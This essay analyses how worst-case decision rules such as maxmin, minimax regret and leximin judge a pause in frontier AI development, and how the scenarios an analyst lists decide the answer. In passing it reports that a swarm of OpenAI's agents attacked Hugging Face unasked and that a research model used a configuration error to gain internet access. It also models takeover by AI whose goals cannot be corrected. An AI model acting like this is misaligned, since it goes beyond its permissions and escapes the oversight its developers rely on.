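# How the choice of scenarios decides what worst-case rules say about pausing AI

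## What worst-case rules are and what pacing AI means

A worst-case rule is a way of choosing between policies by comparing the worst result each could have. Statisticians and economists devised such rules, most of them around 1950, for choices in which nobody can say how probable each result is. People now apply the same reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable AI models in development at any given time. The simplest form of the argument is that advanced AI might cause human extinction, that nobody knows how likely this is, and that governments and companies should therefore slow or stop its development. The rule's result depends largely on which dangers the analyst lists as possible before applying it. It favours a pause if the list includes only dangers from AI, favours going ahead if the list includes only dangers that AI might help to avert, and often cannot rank the two if the list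 includes both.

### Decision tables and four rules

Decision theorists set out this kind of choice as a table. Each row is a policy (an "act"), such as proceeding with frontier AI or pausing it. Each column is a scenario (a "state"), meaning one full way the uncertain facts could turn out. Each cell holds the result of that policy in that scenario. The listed scenarios and results together form the outcome space, and a rule can use only what is in it. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a simplified problem a "small world".

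In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Someone must choose between two options without any idea of the odds. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A's worst result is far worse than B's, so someone following a worst-case rule would pick B. Sunstein adds that A might be the better choice if A were known to be almost certain to bring the $100 and B almost certain to bring the slap.

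Four rules matter for what follows. Write u(a, s) for the value of policy a in scenario s.

Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed maxmin in the 1940s (Sunstein and many others spell it "maximin"). The analyst finds the lowest value in each row, which is that policy's floor, and picks the policy with the highest floor:

Choose a to maximize: min over s of u(a, s)

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989, makes room for partial knowledge of the probabilities. The analyst writes down a set C of probability assignments that the evidence does not exclude, works out each policy's expected value under every one of them, and ranks policies by the lowest:

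Choose a to maximize: min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

This rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when C contains a single assignment, and to maxmin when C contains every possible assignment, because a policy's lowest expected value is then its floor.

Savage's own proposal, from 1951, was minimax regret. Regret here is the gap between what a policy yields in a scenario and what the best available policy would have yielded there. The analyst picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

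Choose a to minimize: max over s of [ (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s) ]

Regret compares each policy with the alternatives, so adding a third policy can change how the first two rank, which cannot happen under maxmin.

In the same year the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of a policy's best and worst values, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses:

Choose a to maximize: α · (max over s of u(a, s)) + (1 − α) · (min over s of u(a, s))

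At α = 0 this is maxmin again.

Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring everything between the best case and the worst, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the blog M-Phi, gives a simplified version. The argument assumes that an analyst's preferences are consistent, and that a policy at least as good as another in every scenario never ranks below it. It also assumes that it makes no difference which scenarios carry which values, as seems right for someone with no probabilities to go on. Finally, it assumes that merging two scenarios changes nothing when each policy has the same value in both.

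Suppose one policy is worth 0, 0 and 100 in three scenarios, and another is worth 100, 100 and 0. Merging the first two scenarios leaves 0 and 100 for the first policy and 100 and 0 for the second. These values differ only in their order, so the analyst must rank the two policies level, although the first fails in two of the three scenarios and the second in only one. A third policy, worth 0, 50 and 100, can rank no lower than the first and no higher than the second, so it is level with both, and its middle value doesn't affect its rank.

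The same post also notes that these assumptions become inconsistent if we add the plausible requirement that a policy must rank higher if it is better in one scenario and no worse in the rest. In practice, when such a rule is applied to AI, adding one extreme scenario can overturn a ranking, while adding any number of intermediate ones will not.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The case for these rules starts from a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each drew in 1921 between risk, where people can assign a probability to every outcome, and uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not assign probabilities. Sunstein treats uncertainty as a matter of degree. Analysts may know only that a probability lies between 10% and 20%, which he calls bounded uncertainty, or they may have no useful limits. He mentions AI as a possible example of uncertainty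 but does not commit to that view.

Published estimates give some support to that view. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in earlier contests) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The two projects asked different questions, and both predate the AI systems of 2026. Still, the estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes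 to check them against.

Some developers doubt that a single figure makes sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed. It depends, he says, on how carefully companies build the systems and how societies govern them, and the right choices could make it very small. If he is right, a forecaster who says 5% has already guessed which policy people will follow, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to use the figure to choose the policy.

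One old way to handle unknown probabilities is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats scenarios as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Sunstein finds this arbitrary because ignorance is no better a reason for equal probabilities than for unequal ones. Maxmin avoids the problem because it doesn't use probabilities.

The rule's defenders have usually been careful about where to use it. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose account Sunstein follows, thought it most fitting when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Extinction meets the third condition, and the spread of estimates largely meets the first. It is much less clear that the second holds. Amodei believes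 AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who agrees with him, or who has one of those diseases, will care a great deal about gains above the minimum.

### What pacing means in 2026

Public debate in 2026 has seldom been about a simple choice between stopping AI development and continuing it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. They wanted the option to buy time, but did not ask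 for a pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check, not halting training. He thought an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman,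 agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The developers' own pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September, according to a timeline of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest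 AI model*.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei said publicly that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if safety work had not gone far enough by then. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay might simply fall between two training runs, when the computers would have had other work anyway.

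In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called a real stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*. They favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

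A day later, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide them.

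Lifland also estimates how much delay the milder steps would bring. Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. By the group's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try 14 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the practice lasted. The six-week pretraining delay would add only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland says that the distributions behind the waiting-period medians are wide, and he suspects that the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were five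 times as high, a six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks.

In a decision table, the "pausing" row means that frontier development stops everywhere for the whole pause, which no developer has yet done. This simplification is useful at the start because a worst-case rule is easiest to follow when the policies are very different.

### A table with two scenarios

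Consider a simple example with two policies, pausing and going ahead, and two scenarios. In one scenario frontier AI turns out to be safe, and in the other it causes human extinction if developers go ahead. In arbitrary units, extinction is worth 0 and a future with safe advanced AI is worth 100. Pausing is worth 60 in both scenarios, because the world continues as it is.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is not safe |
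|---|---|---|
| Proceeding | 100 | 0 |
| Pausing | 60 | 60 |

Some problems of this kind need no special rule. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having whatever the probabilities. But here neither policy is better in both columns, so the analyst has to decide how to weigh one column against the other.

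Maxmin selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. The worst outcome is 0 for proceeding and 60 for pausing, so maxmin selects pausing. We can apply the other rules to the same four numbers if we define AI hazard as the probability that AI itself causes the catastrophe, given that developers proceed.

| Rule | Proceeding | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | floor of 0 | floor of 60 | Pause |
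| Minimax regret | largest regret 60 | largest regret 40 | Pause |
| Hurwicz rule with weight α on the best case | 100α | 60 | Pause if α is below 0.6 |
| Maxmin expected utility, with an AI hazard of at most h | 100(1 − h) | 60 | Pause if h is above 0.4 |

The agreement between the first two rows depends on the value assigned to the paused world. If that value were 1 instead of 60, maxmin would still pick the pause, since 1 is more than 0, but minimax regret would switch to proceeding at any value below 50. Maxmin is the only one of the four rules that needs just a ranking of the results from worst to best. The other three depend on the size of the gaps between results, which nobody has measured.

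An analyst who trusted a single probability would proceed at any AI hazard below 40%, and the survey medians of 0.38%, 3% and 5% are all far below that. With these numbers, then, an analyst would favor pausing only by refusing to settle on one probability or by allowing that the hazard could be very high. But the 40% threshold depends on the invented value of 60 for the paused world. Someone who valued that world at 97 would pause at a hazard of 5%.

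The figure of 60 is also suspect because it appears in both of the pause's cells. The analyst assumes that a pause binds everyone, although Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The analyst also assumes that the pause never ends in the same gamble a few years later. And "the world as it is" contains nuclear weapons, pandemics and many other threats to civilization, some of which advanced AI might help to prevent. Sunstein warns that eliminating one worst case can create uncertain risks of its own. None of these risks can lower the pause's worst-case value in this table, because it has no column in which they occur.

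## Counting only the dangers that come from AI

The two-scenario table is a small example of a narrow framing, a set of outcomes in which the only catastrophes are ones AI itself could cause. An analyst can adopt such a framing without noticing, simply by asking how AI could go wrong.

### Building the list

The analyst starts from the policy of going ahead and traces the ways it could end in disaster. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this with a decision tree. The tree starts with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can, which has probability p₁. Such AI then takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. If it does, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that people cannot correct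 its goals later, when circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human power is then:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

With all four probabilities at 0.5, the total is about 19%.

Every path to disaster in this tree begins with the arrival of AI, so p₁ multiplies both terms. A pause that prevents the arrival sets p₁ to 0, and the probability of doom is then 0 whatever the other three numbers are. This reflects the main assumption of a narrow framing, that not building AI gives the same safe result in every scenario. This assumption is why both entries in the pausing row of the two-scenario table are 60.

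Growiec and Prettner also describe several ways AI in control could destroy humanity. It might place no value on people, or pursue a measure of welfare that omits something they need to survive or includes something lethal. It might ignore side effects of economic growth until they become deadly, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. An analyst using maxmin can put all of these in one column if they end in extinction. Adding more AI disasters cannot change the ranking, because the floor for proceeding is already 0 and none of them can lower the floor for pausing.

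### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls used maxmin for an imagined choice in which people settle the principles of justice for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. His three conditions for using it were that people have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and that the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he later said that the first condition plays a minor role and that the other two are crucial.

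Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. Precautionary principles hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. In their strong forms they seem to forbid almost everything, since almost everything could do serious harm. Gardiner's "core" principle recommends maxmin only where Rawls's conditions hold and the threats are realistic. He claimed that it matches people's intuitions about central cases of precaution, including the standard environmental ones. *There is no core to precaution* argues instead that precaution is a set of different practices that no single rule can capture. Even if that objection is right, the three conditions are a useful test of whether maxmin suits a particular decision.

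Risk estimates vary widely enough to largely meet the first condition. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites forecasts whose 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. But an analyst who is confident that the AI hazard is below the table's 40% threshold can favor proceeding without knowing whether it is 0.1% or 10%. Poor information makes a strong case for maxmin only when the plausible range includes the probability at which the choice would change.

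Extinction meets the third condition when there are only two policies, but Rawls ran into trouble when he considered more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that he accepted maximin alone could not justify his "difference principle", which favours whatever arrangement makes the worst-off people best off. Some rival theories also guarantee everyone an adequate minimum, so their worst outcomes are acceptable and the third condition fails. Similarly, if AI could be developed slowly with a worst outcome people could live with, there would be no special reason to use maximin to choose between that policy and a full pause. But a slower policy has a tolerable worst outcome only if developers would be certain to discover a fatal problem in time to stop.

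The second condition causes the most difficulty. In the table, pausing gives up 40 of the 100 units that safe AI would bring. Someone who cared little about gains above the guaranteed minimum would have valued the pause at 95 or 99. Someone who values it at 60 cares about those gains, so by Rawls's own account maxmin suits them poorly.

Among real people, the seriously ill have the most reason to care about those gains, but the length of the pause matters too. The second condition is easier to meet for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent ban, because a short pause mostly postpones the benefits while a ban gives them up.

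### A speed limit with a worst-case guarantee

Economists have also used worst-case reasoning to set the pace of a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator and a firm that is scaling up a new technology. The technology is either beneficial (θ = 1) or harmful (θ = 0), and the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of how likely each is. In each period the firm chooses a level l of development or deployment, which it can raise later but never lower.

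Society's payoff in each period, v(θ, l), is zero at l = 0. It rises with l if the technology is beneficial and falls with l if it is harmful. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. The firm therefore bears less of the harm than society does, or gets more of the gains, which makes it more willing to take risks.

There are two ways to learn which kind of technology it is. Scaling up reveals something, but the firm cannot undo it. Waiting also reveals something, but it delays any benefits. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, which does not know what else the firm might find out or how far its preferences differ from society's. The regulator imagines that an adversary chooses both, and looks for the policy φ with the best guarantee:

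Choose φ to maximize: min over F and U of E[ Σ β^(t−1) · V(μₜ, ℓₜ) ]

Here F is the firm's information and U its preferences. V is the expected payoff to society at the level ℓₜ that the firm chooses, given its belief μₜ about the technology. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

The best policy is a cap set at the path the regulator would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the cap and may not go above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit because the cap changes as the regulator learns more. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guarantee against every kind of private information and every preference of the assumed form. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy with this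 guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The proof starts with the case where the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then beat direct control by the regulator, so the guarantee cannot be higher than what direct control achieves. It isn't lower either. The firm is less cautious than society, so its reasons for staying below the cap would make society hold back too.

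A one-period version with the numbers from the two-scenario table shows why the cap matters. In this version, 60 is subtracted from every cell, so that pausing is worth 0, and the firm bears only a third of the harm.

| | AI is safe | AI is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeding, value to society | 40 | −60 |
| Proceeding, value to the firm | 40 | −20 |
| Pausing, value to either | 0 | 0 |

Society gains from proceeding if the AI hazard is below 40%, and the firm gains if it is below about 67%. Suppose both start with a hazard of 70%, so neither wants to proceed. The firm then runs a private safety test that every safe system passes and that catches one dangerous system in seven. The system passes 90% of the time, and a pass lowers the hazard to 67%, at which the firm is just willing to proceed. Society's expected payoff is then 40 − 100 × 0.67, or about −27, each time the firm proceeds, and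 −24 overall. Without the test, the firm would not proceed and society's payoff would be 0. A regulator that starts from 70% and has no access to the test sets the cap at zero, which prevents the loss.

At a starting hazard of 30%, the regulator would let the firm proceed, and society could expect at least 10. The firm would stop only if private information raised the hazard above 67%, and stopping would then be better for society.

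In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of learning "weak optimism". Each period without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, but not confident enough to justify continuing from society's point of view. They think this pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as an AI catastrophe would be. They say that robustness to the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it here because, without a hard limit, even a small difference between the firm's preferences and society's can lead to unlimited losses.

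The guarantee covers only the worst cases that the adversary can choose. The adversary controls the firm's information and preferences, but the probability that the technology is harmful is fixed from the start. The payoff from having no technology is also fixed, at zero in both states and in every period, so a regulator that never allows the technology to begin always gets zero. The model therefore leaves out any war or pandemic that the technology would have prevented and that occurs while the regulator waits.

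If an analyst knows how much preventing a pandemic is worth, they can treat zero as a baseline and count the prevention among the benefits in v(1, l). But the model then treats prevention as a known benefit, and the adversary still cannot choose a scenario in which waiting is the dangerous option.

The model does include the loss from delayed benefits. If β is 0.95, a gain of 40 that arrives one period late counts as 38, so waiting loses 2. However long the delay, discounting can only shrink that gain towards zero. An outside catastrophe would be much worse, because it would destroy the world that the original table valued at 60. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model so that safety work can turn a harmful technology into a beneficial one over time, more slowly if the technology's level is already high. This gives the regulator another reason to wait, and the extension includes no process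 by which waiting makes things worse.

So the theorem is a good argument for a cap where a firm is less cautious than society and knows more than its regulator. It is not an argument for a pause in particular, since a regulator who thought the technology was probably safe could set a high cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the limits to democratic deliberation.

### Caution without a worst-case rule

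*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot give scenarios precise probabilities should choose as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance gives worse scenarios extra attention even when their probabilities are known. Growiec and Prettner argue for caution without relying on either. They model a hypothetical social planner who maximizes ordinary expected utility. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner rejects transformative AI in nearly all their scenarios unless the technology is almost completely safe.

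In their model, consumption without transformative AI grows by 1.75% a year forever, with no risk of extinction. With transformative AI it could grow by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once, which is worth 0. The utility of consumption C is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

In this formula θ stands for risk aversion, not the state of the technology. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), so even limitless wealth adds only a finite amount. When θ is 1 or less there is no ceiling. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C.) If W₀ is total discounted utility without transformative AI and W_A is the total with AI that turns out well, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) · W_A, which gives:

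p = 1 − W₀ / W_A

The table below uses their results for a discount rate of 3% a year. The last column puts them on the scale of the two-scenario table, where safe AI is worth 100.

| Risk aversion θ | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts | Value of the world without transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Negligible, because success is worth infinitely much |
| 1 | 45% | 55 |
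| 1.5 | 0.28% | 99.7 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 99.999 |

Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as realistic because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. (The corresponding limit is 0.28% in their table and discussion, but 0.0028% in one passage.) With the same settings, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the danger kept growing as consumption grew, the planner would never accept it.

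The last column connects these results to Rawls. At a risk aversion (θ) of 1.5, the world without transformative AI is worth 99.7, so the planner cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. This meets Rawls's second condition, but only because of how the model values consumption. The published limits imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. When θ is 1.5, that much consumption gives 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so even unlimited abundance could add only the remaining 0.5%.

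If today's consumption were instead 100 times that zero level, the same formula would give a highest acceptable risk of about 6%. That exceeds the expert surveys' medians of 3% and 5%, so a planner who believed either figure would go ahead. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about their results because they use a single number for both how willing people are to let consumption vary over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

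In the main calculations, their planner also faces no risk of extinction on the path without transformative AI. Replacing maxmin with expected utility therefore does not remove the assumption that a pause is safe.

### When it is reasonable to leave other dangers out

One defence of the narrow framing is that institutions divide up their work. An aviation authority does not approve an unsafe aircraft because it might carry medicine. Similarly, a legislature could tell an AI regulator to prevent AI disasters and leave pandemics to the health ministry. The regulator probably couldn't estimate how much a future model would help against a pandemic. This arrangement is sensible as long as somebody else compares the dangers and can overrule the regulator. It is much less sensible for a treaty on a worldwide pause, because the governments negotiating it are responsible for all the dangers and nobody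 above them can correct an omission.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a legal version of the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They base this on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. If they are right, a state cannot excuse inaction on AI by citing scientific uncertainty. But they also hold that precaution now extends to existential risks in general, and the right to life protects people from pandemics as well as from AI. A state that slowed AI and thereby left its citizens more exposed to some other catastrophe would have to justify that under the same principles.

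Responsibility is a better reason for counting only the dangers from AI when the question is what a company may do. Many people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one, and a developer whose system kills millions has caused one. Also, if developers could offset the risks they create with the disasters their products might prevent, they could justify almost any risk by naming a large enough disaster, and they would have a strong financial interest in doing so. Under a narrow framing, they have to show that the system itself is safe. This works well for licensing and liability, but less well for a government that already has a duty to protect people from the other dangers, whether or not it caused them.

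The case for leaving a danger out is strongest when the policy cannot affect it. Suppose a burst of gamma rays near the solar system would end civilization with or without advanced AI. Including it adds a column to the two-scenario table with 0 in both rows. Both policies then have a worst outcome of 0, so maxmin can no longer rank them, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Minimax regret is unaffected, because neither policy does worse than the other in the new column. An analyst who uses maxmin therefore has to leave such dangers out to rank the policies.

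Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion for expected utility. In their model, a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate, as long as AI does not change that risk. Raising the rate from 3% to 5%, which is like adding an outside risk of two percentage points a year, lowers the highest acceptable AI risk only from 0.280% to 0.278%.

That condition is doubtful for pandemics and nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI could design vaccines or enforce disarmament, but it could also design pathogens or make a nuclear conflict more likely to escalate. They treat this as a secondary issue because they think the risk from unsafe AI is several orders of magnitude larger than these other risks. They roughly estimate that humanity could expect to survive a few hundred thousand years or more if it faced only natural dangers,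 that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of 10 or 100, and that unsafe AI would reduce it to decades.

Even so, small risks from other sources matter when the acceptable AI risk is so small. An expected lifespan of 10,000 years, which is within their range, means a risk of about 1 in 10,000 each year. If safe AI removed that risk completely, their formula would raise the highest acceptable AI risk from 0.28% to about 0.6%. The planner would still refuse AI at the survey medians of 3% or 5%, but more than half of the new limit would come from a danger that is left out when only AI's dangers are counted.

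## Counting every danger to civilization

During a pause, a pandemic or nuclear war could strike that advanced AI would have prevented. A wide framing counts such dangers by including every danger to civilization in the outcome space, whatever its cause. Adopting this framing leaves maxmin without a recommendation and reverses the recommendations of several other rules.

### Four scenarios

The two-scenario table covered only whether AI is safe. A wider table also includes whether civilization faces a different catastrophe, which only safe advanced AI would avert. Combining the two questions gives four scenarios. The values are the same as before, and any outcome in which a catastrophe destroys civilization is worth 0.

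| Policy | AI safe, no other catastrophe | AI unsafe, no other catastrophe | AI safe, other catastrophe | AI unsafe, other catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeding | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pausing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the third scenario, developers paused when they could have built an AI that would have saved everyone. In the fourth, civilization ends whether or not they pause. The table favors AI by assuming that a safe system would certainly stop the other catastrophe and that vaccines, treaties or luck never would.

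Maxmin gives three different answers, depending on which columns the analyst keeps:

| Dangers counted | Scenarios kept | Floor for proceeding | Floor for pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's dangers only | First and second | 0 | 60 | Pause |
| Other dangers only, with AI assumed safe | First and third | 100 | 0 | Proceed |
| All dangers | All four | 0 | 0 | Tie |

If the analyst counts only the other dangers, proceeding is better than pausing in both remaining columns, so no sensible rule would pick the pause. That list is as one-sided as a list of only AI disasters, though few people would present it as a cautious analysis.

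The tie follows from a general fact about floors. Suppose an analyst extends a list of scenarios S to a longer list T that contains all of S. A policy's lowest value over T is either its old floor or the lowest value among the additions, whichever is smaller:

min over T of u(a, s) = min { min over S of u(a, s), min over T∖S of u(a, s) } ≤ min over S of u(a, s)

Adding scenarios can therefore lower an option's floor but never raise it. Proceeding already has a floor of 0, the bottom of the scale, so no added scenario can lower it. The pause has a floor of 60, which falls to 0 with the first added scenario in which pausing ends in extinction. Both floors are then 0, and adding more scenarios cannot separate them. A maxmin argument for a pause works only if the analyst has left out every scenario in which a pause ends as badly as unsafe AI.

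A tie under maxmin doesn't mean the two policies are equally good. The rule would also tie a policy worth 100 in three scenarios and 0 in the fourth with one worth 1 in those three and 0 in the fourth.

The tie is also fragile. Many nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors. If the other catastrophe were worth 5 instead of 0, the worst outcome of pausing would be worth 5, and maxmin would pick the pause again. The size of the gap doesn't affect maxmin's choice, but it would matter greatly to someone who counts people not yet born and so considers extinction far worse than a disaster with survivors. The result therefore depends on how the worst thing AI could do compares with the worst thing that could happen without it, and hardly anyone makes that comparison with confidence.

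### Rules that change sides

Three other rules favour the pause when the table has two scenarios but proceeding when it has four. One of them, equal weighting, follows the principle of insufficient reason by treating all scenarios as equally likely and compares the options' average outcomes.

| Rule | AI's dangers only | All four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Proceeding 60, pausing 40: pause | Proceeding 60, pausing 100: proceed |
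| Hurwicz rule at α = 0.5 | Proceeding 50, pausing 60: pause | Proceeding 50, pausing 30: proceed |
| Equal weighting | Proceeding 50, pausing 60: pause | Proceeding 50, pausing 30: proceed |

The largest regret for pausing is now 100, in the third scenario, where pausing yields 0 and proceeding yields 100. The largest regret for proceeding is still 60, in the scenario where AI is unsafe and nothing else goes wrong. Both policies have the same worst value, so their ranking under the Hurwicz rule depends only on their best values, which are 100 for proceeding and 60 for pausing. Proceeding therefore ranks higher at any α above 0.

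These results are less sensitive to the invented value of the paused world than the earlier ones. In the two-scenario table, minimax regret switched from pausing to proceeding when that value fell below 50. In the four-scenario table, all three rules favour proceeding at any value below 100. They still favour it if the other catastrophe is worth 5.

But equal weighting amounts to assuming an AI hazard of 50% and an equal chance of another catastrophe that only AI could stop. Nobody has offered evidence for the second figure. Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule use no probabilities, so a pandemic with a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization counts for as much as a likely one. Under any of these three rules, an analyst can change the advice from pausing to proceeding by listing one remote danger that AI would avert.

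### Dangers that neither policy affects

The fourth column works like the gamma-ray burst described earlier, or like an asteroid that would strike with or without advanced AI. Both policies yield 0 in it, which is enough to remove maxmin's preference for a pause. The fourth column would produce the tie in the full table even without the third, so the tie doesn't depend on AI's ability to save anyone.

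The asteroid has no effect on minimax regret, just as the gamma-ray burst had none. If the asteroid is added to the two-scenario table, equal weighting still favours the pause, with an average of 40 against 33 for proceeding. The Hurwicz rule at one half switches to proceeding, by 50 to 30, as it did when the added scenario was one that AI would have prevented. Only minimax regret and equal weighting treat a catastrophe that AI could stop differently from one that nobody could.

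In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), the economist Eric Maskin proposed a formal requirement that adding scenarios in which all the options are equivalent should not affect the choice between them. Maxmin and the Hurwicz rule both violate it. An analyst could avoid the problem by omitting such scenarios, but would first have to decide which dangers AI would leave unchanged.

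### Breaking the tie with the next-worst result

One natural fix is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, which still puts the worst case first but adds a tie-break. It compares the worst results of two policies. If those are equal, it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, until it finds a difference.

In order from worst to best, proceeding yields 0, 0, 100, 100 and pausing yields 0, 0, 60, 60. The lists first differ in the third place, where 100 is higher than 60, so proceeding ranks higher under leximin. The asteroid doesn't affect this ranking because it adds one more 0 to each list.

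Now suppose the analyst describes the second scenario in more detail. Growiec and Prettner's decision tree has two routes to disaster, goals that are wrong from the start and goals that people cannot correct later. Giving each route its own column splits "AI unsafe, no other catastrophe" in two, with 0 for proceeding and 60 for pausing in both:

| Policy | Results from worst to best before the split | Results from worst to best after the split |
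|---|---|---|
| Proceeding | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 |
| Pausing | 0, 0, 60, 60 | 0, 0, 60, 60, 60 |

At the third place pausing now has 60 and proceeding has 0, so leximin picks the pause, even though nothing about the world has changed. A supporter of AI could split "AI safe, other catastrophe" into a pandemic and a nuclear war, which would make leximin pick proceeding again. With these values, the rule only counts the columns in which each policy ends in extinction, so it favors whichever side divides the other policy's disasters into more columns.

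Equal weighting has the same weakness, though showing it in this table requires splitting the second scenario into three columns. Proceeding then averages 33 and pausing averages 40.

The mathematician John Milnor studied such problems by asking which general requirements, or axioms, each rule satisfies. He first wrote up this work in a research memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), and published it in 1954. Under one of his axioms, column duplication, adding an exact copy of a column must not change the ranking. This is the same as Hurwicz's assumption about merging scenarios. Maskin thinks it captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom, because someone who knows nothing about the scenarios has no reason to care how many pieces they are divided into.

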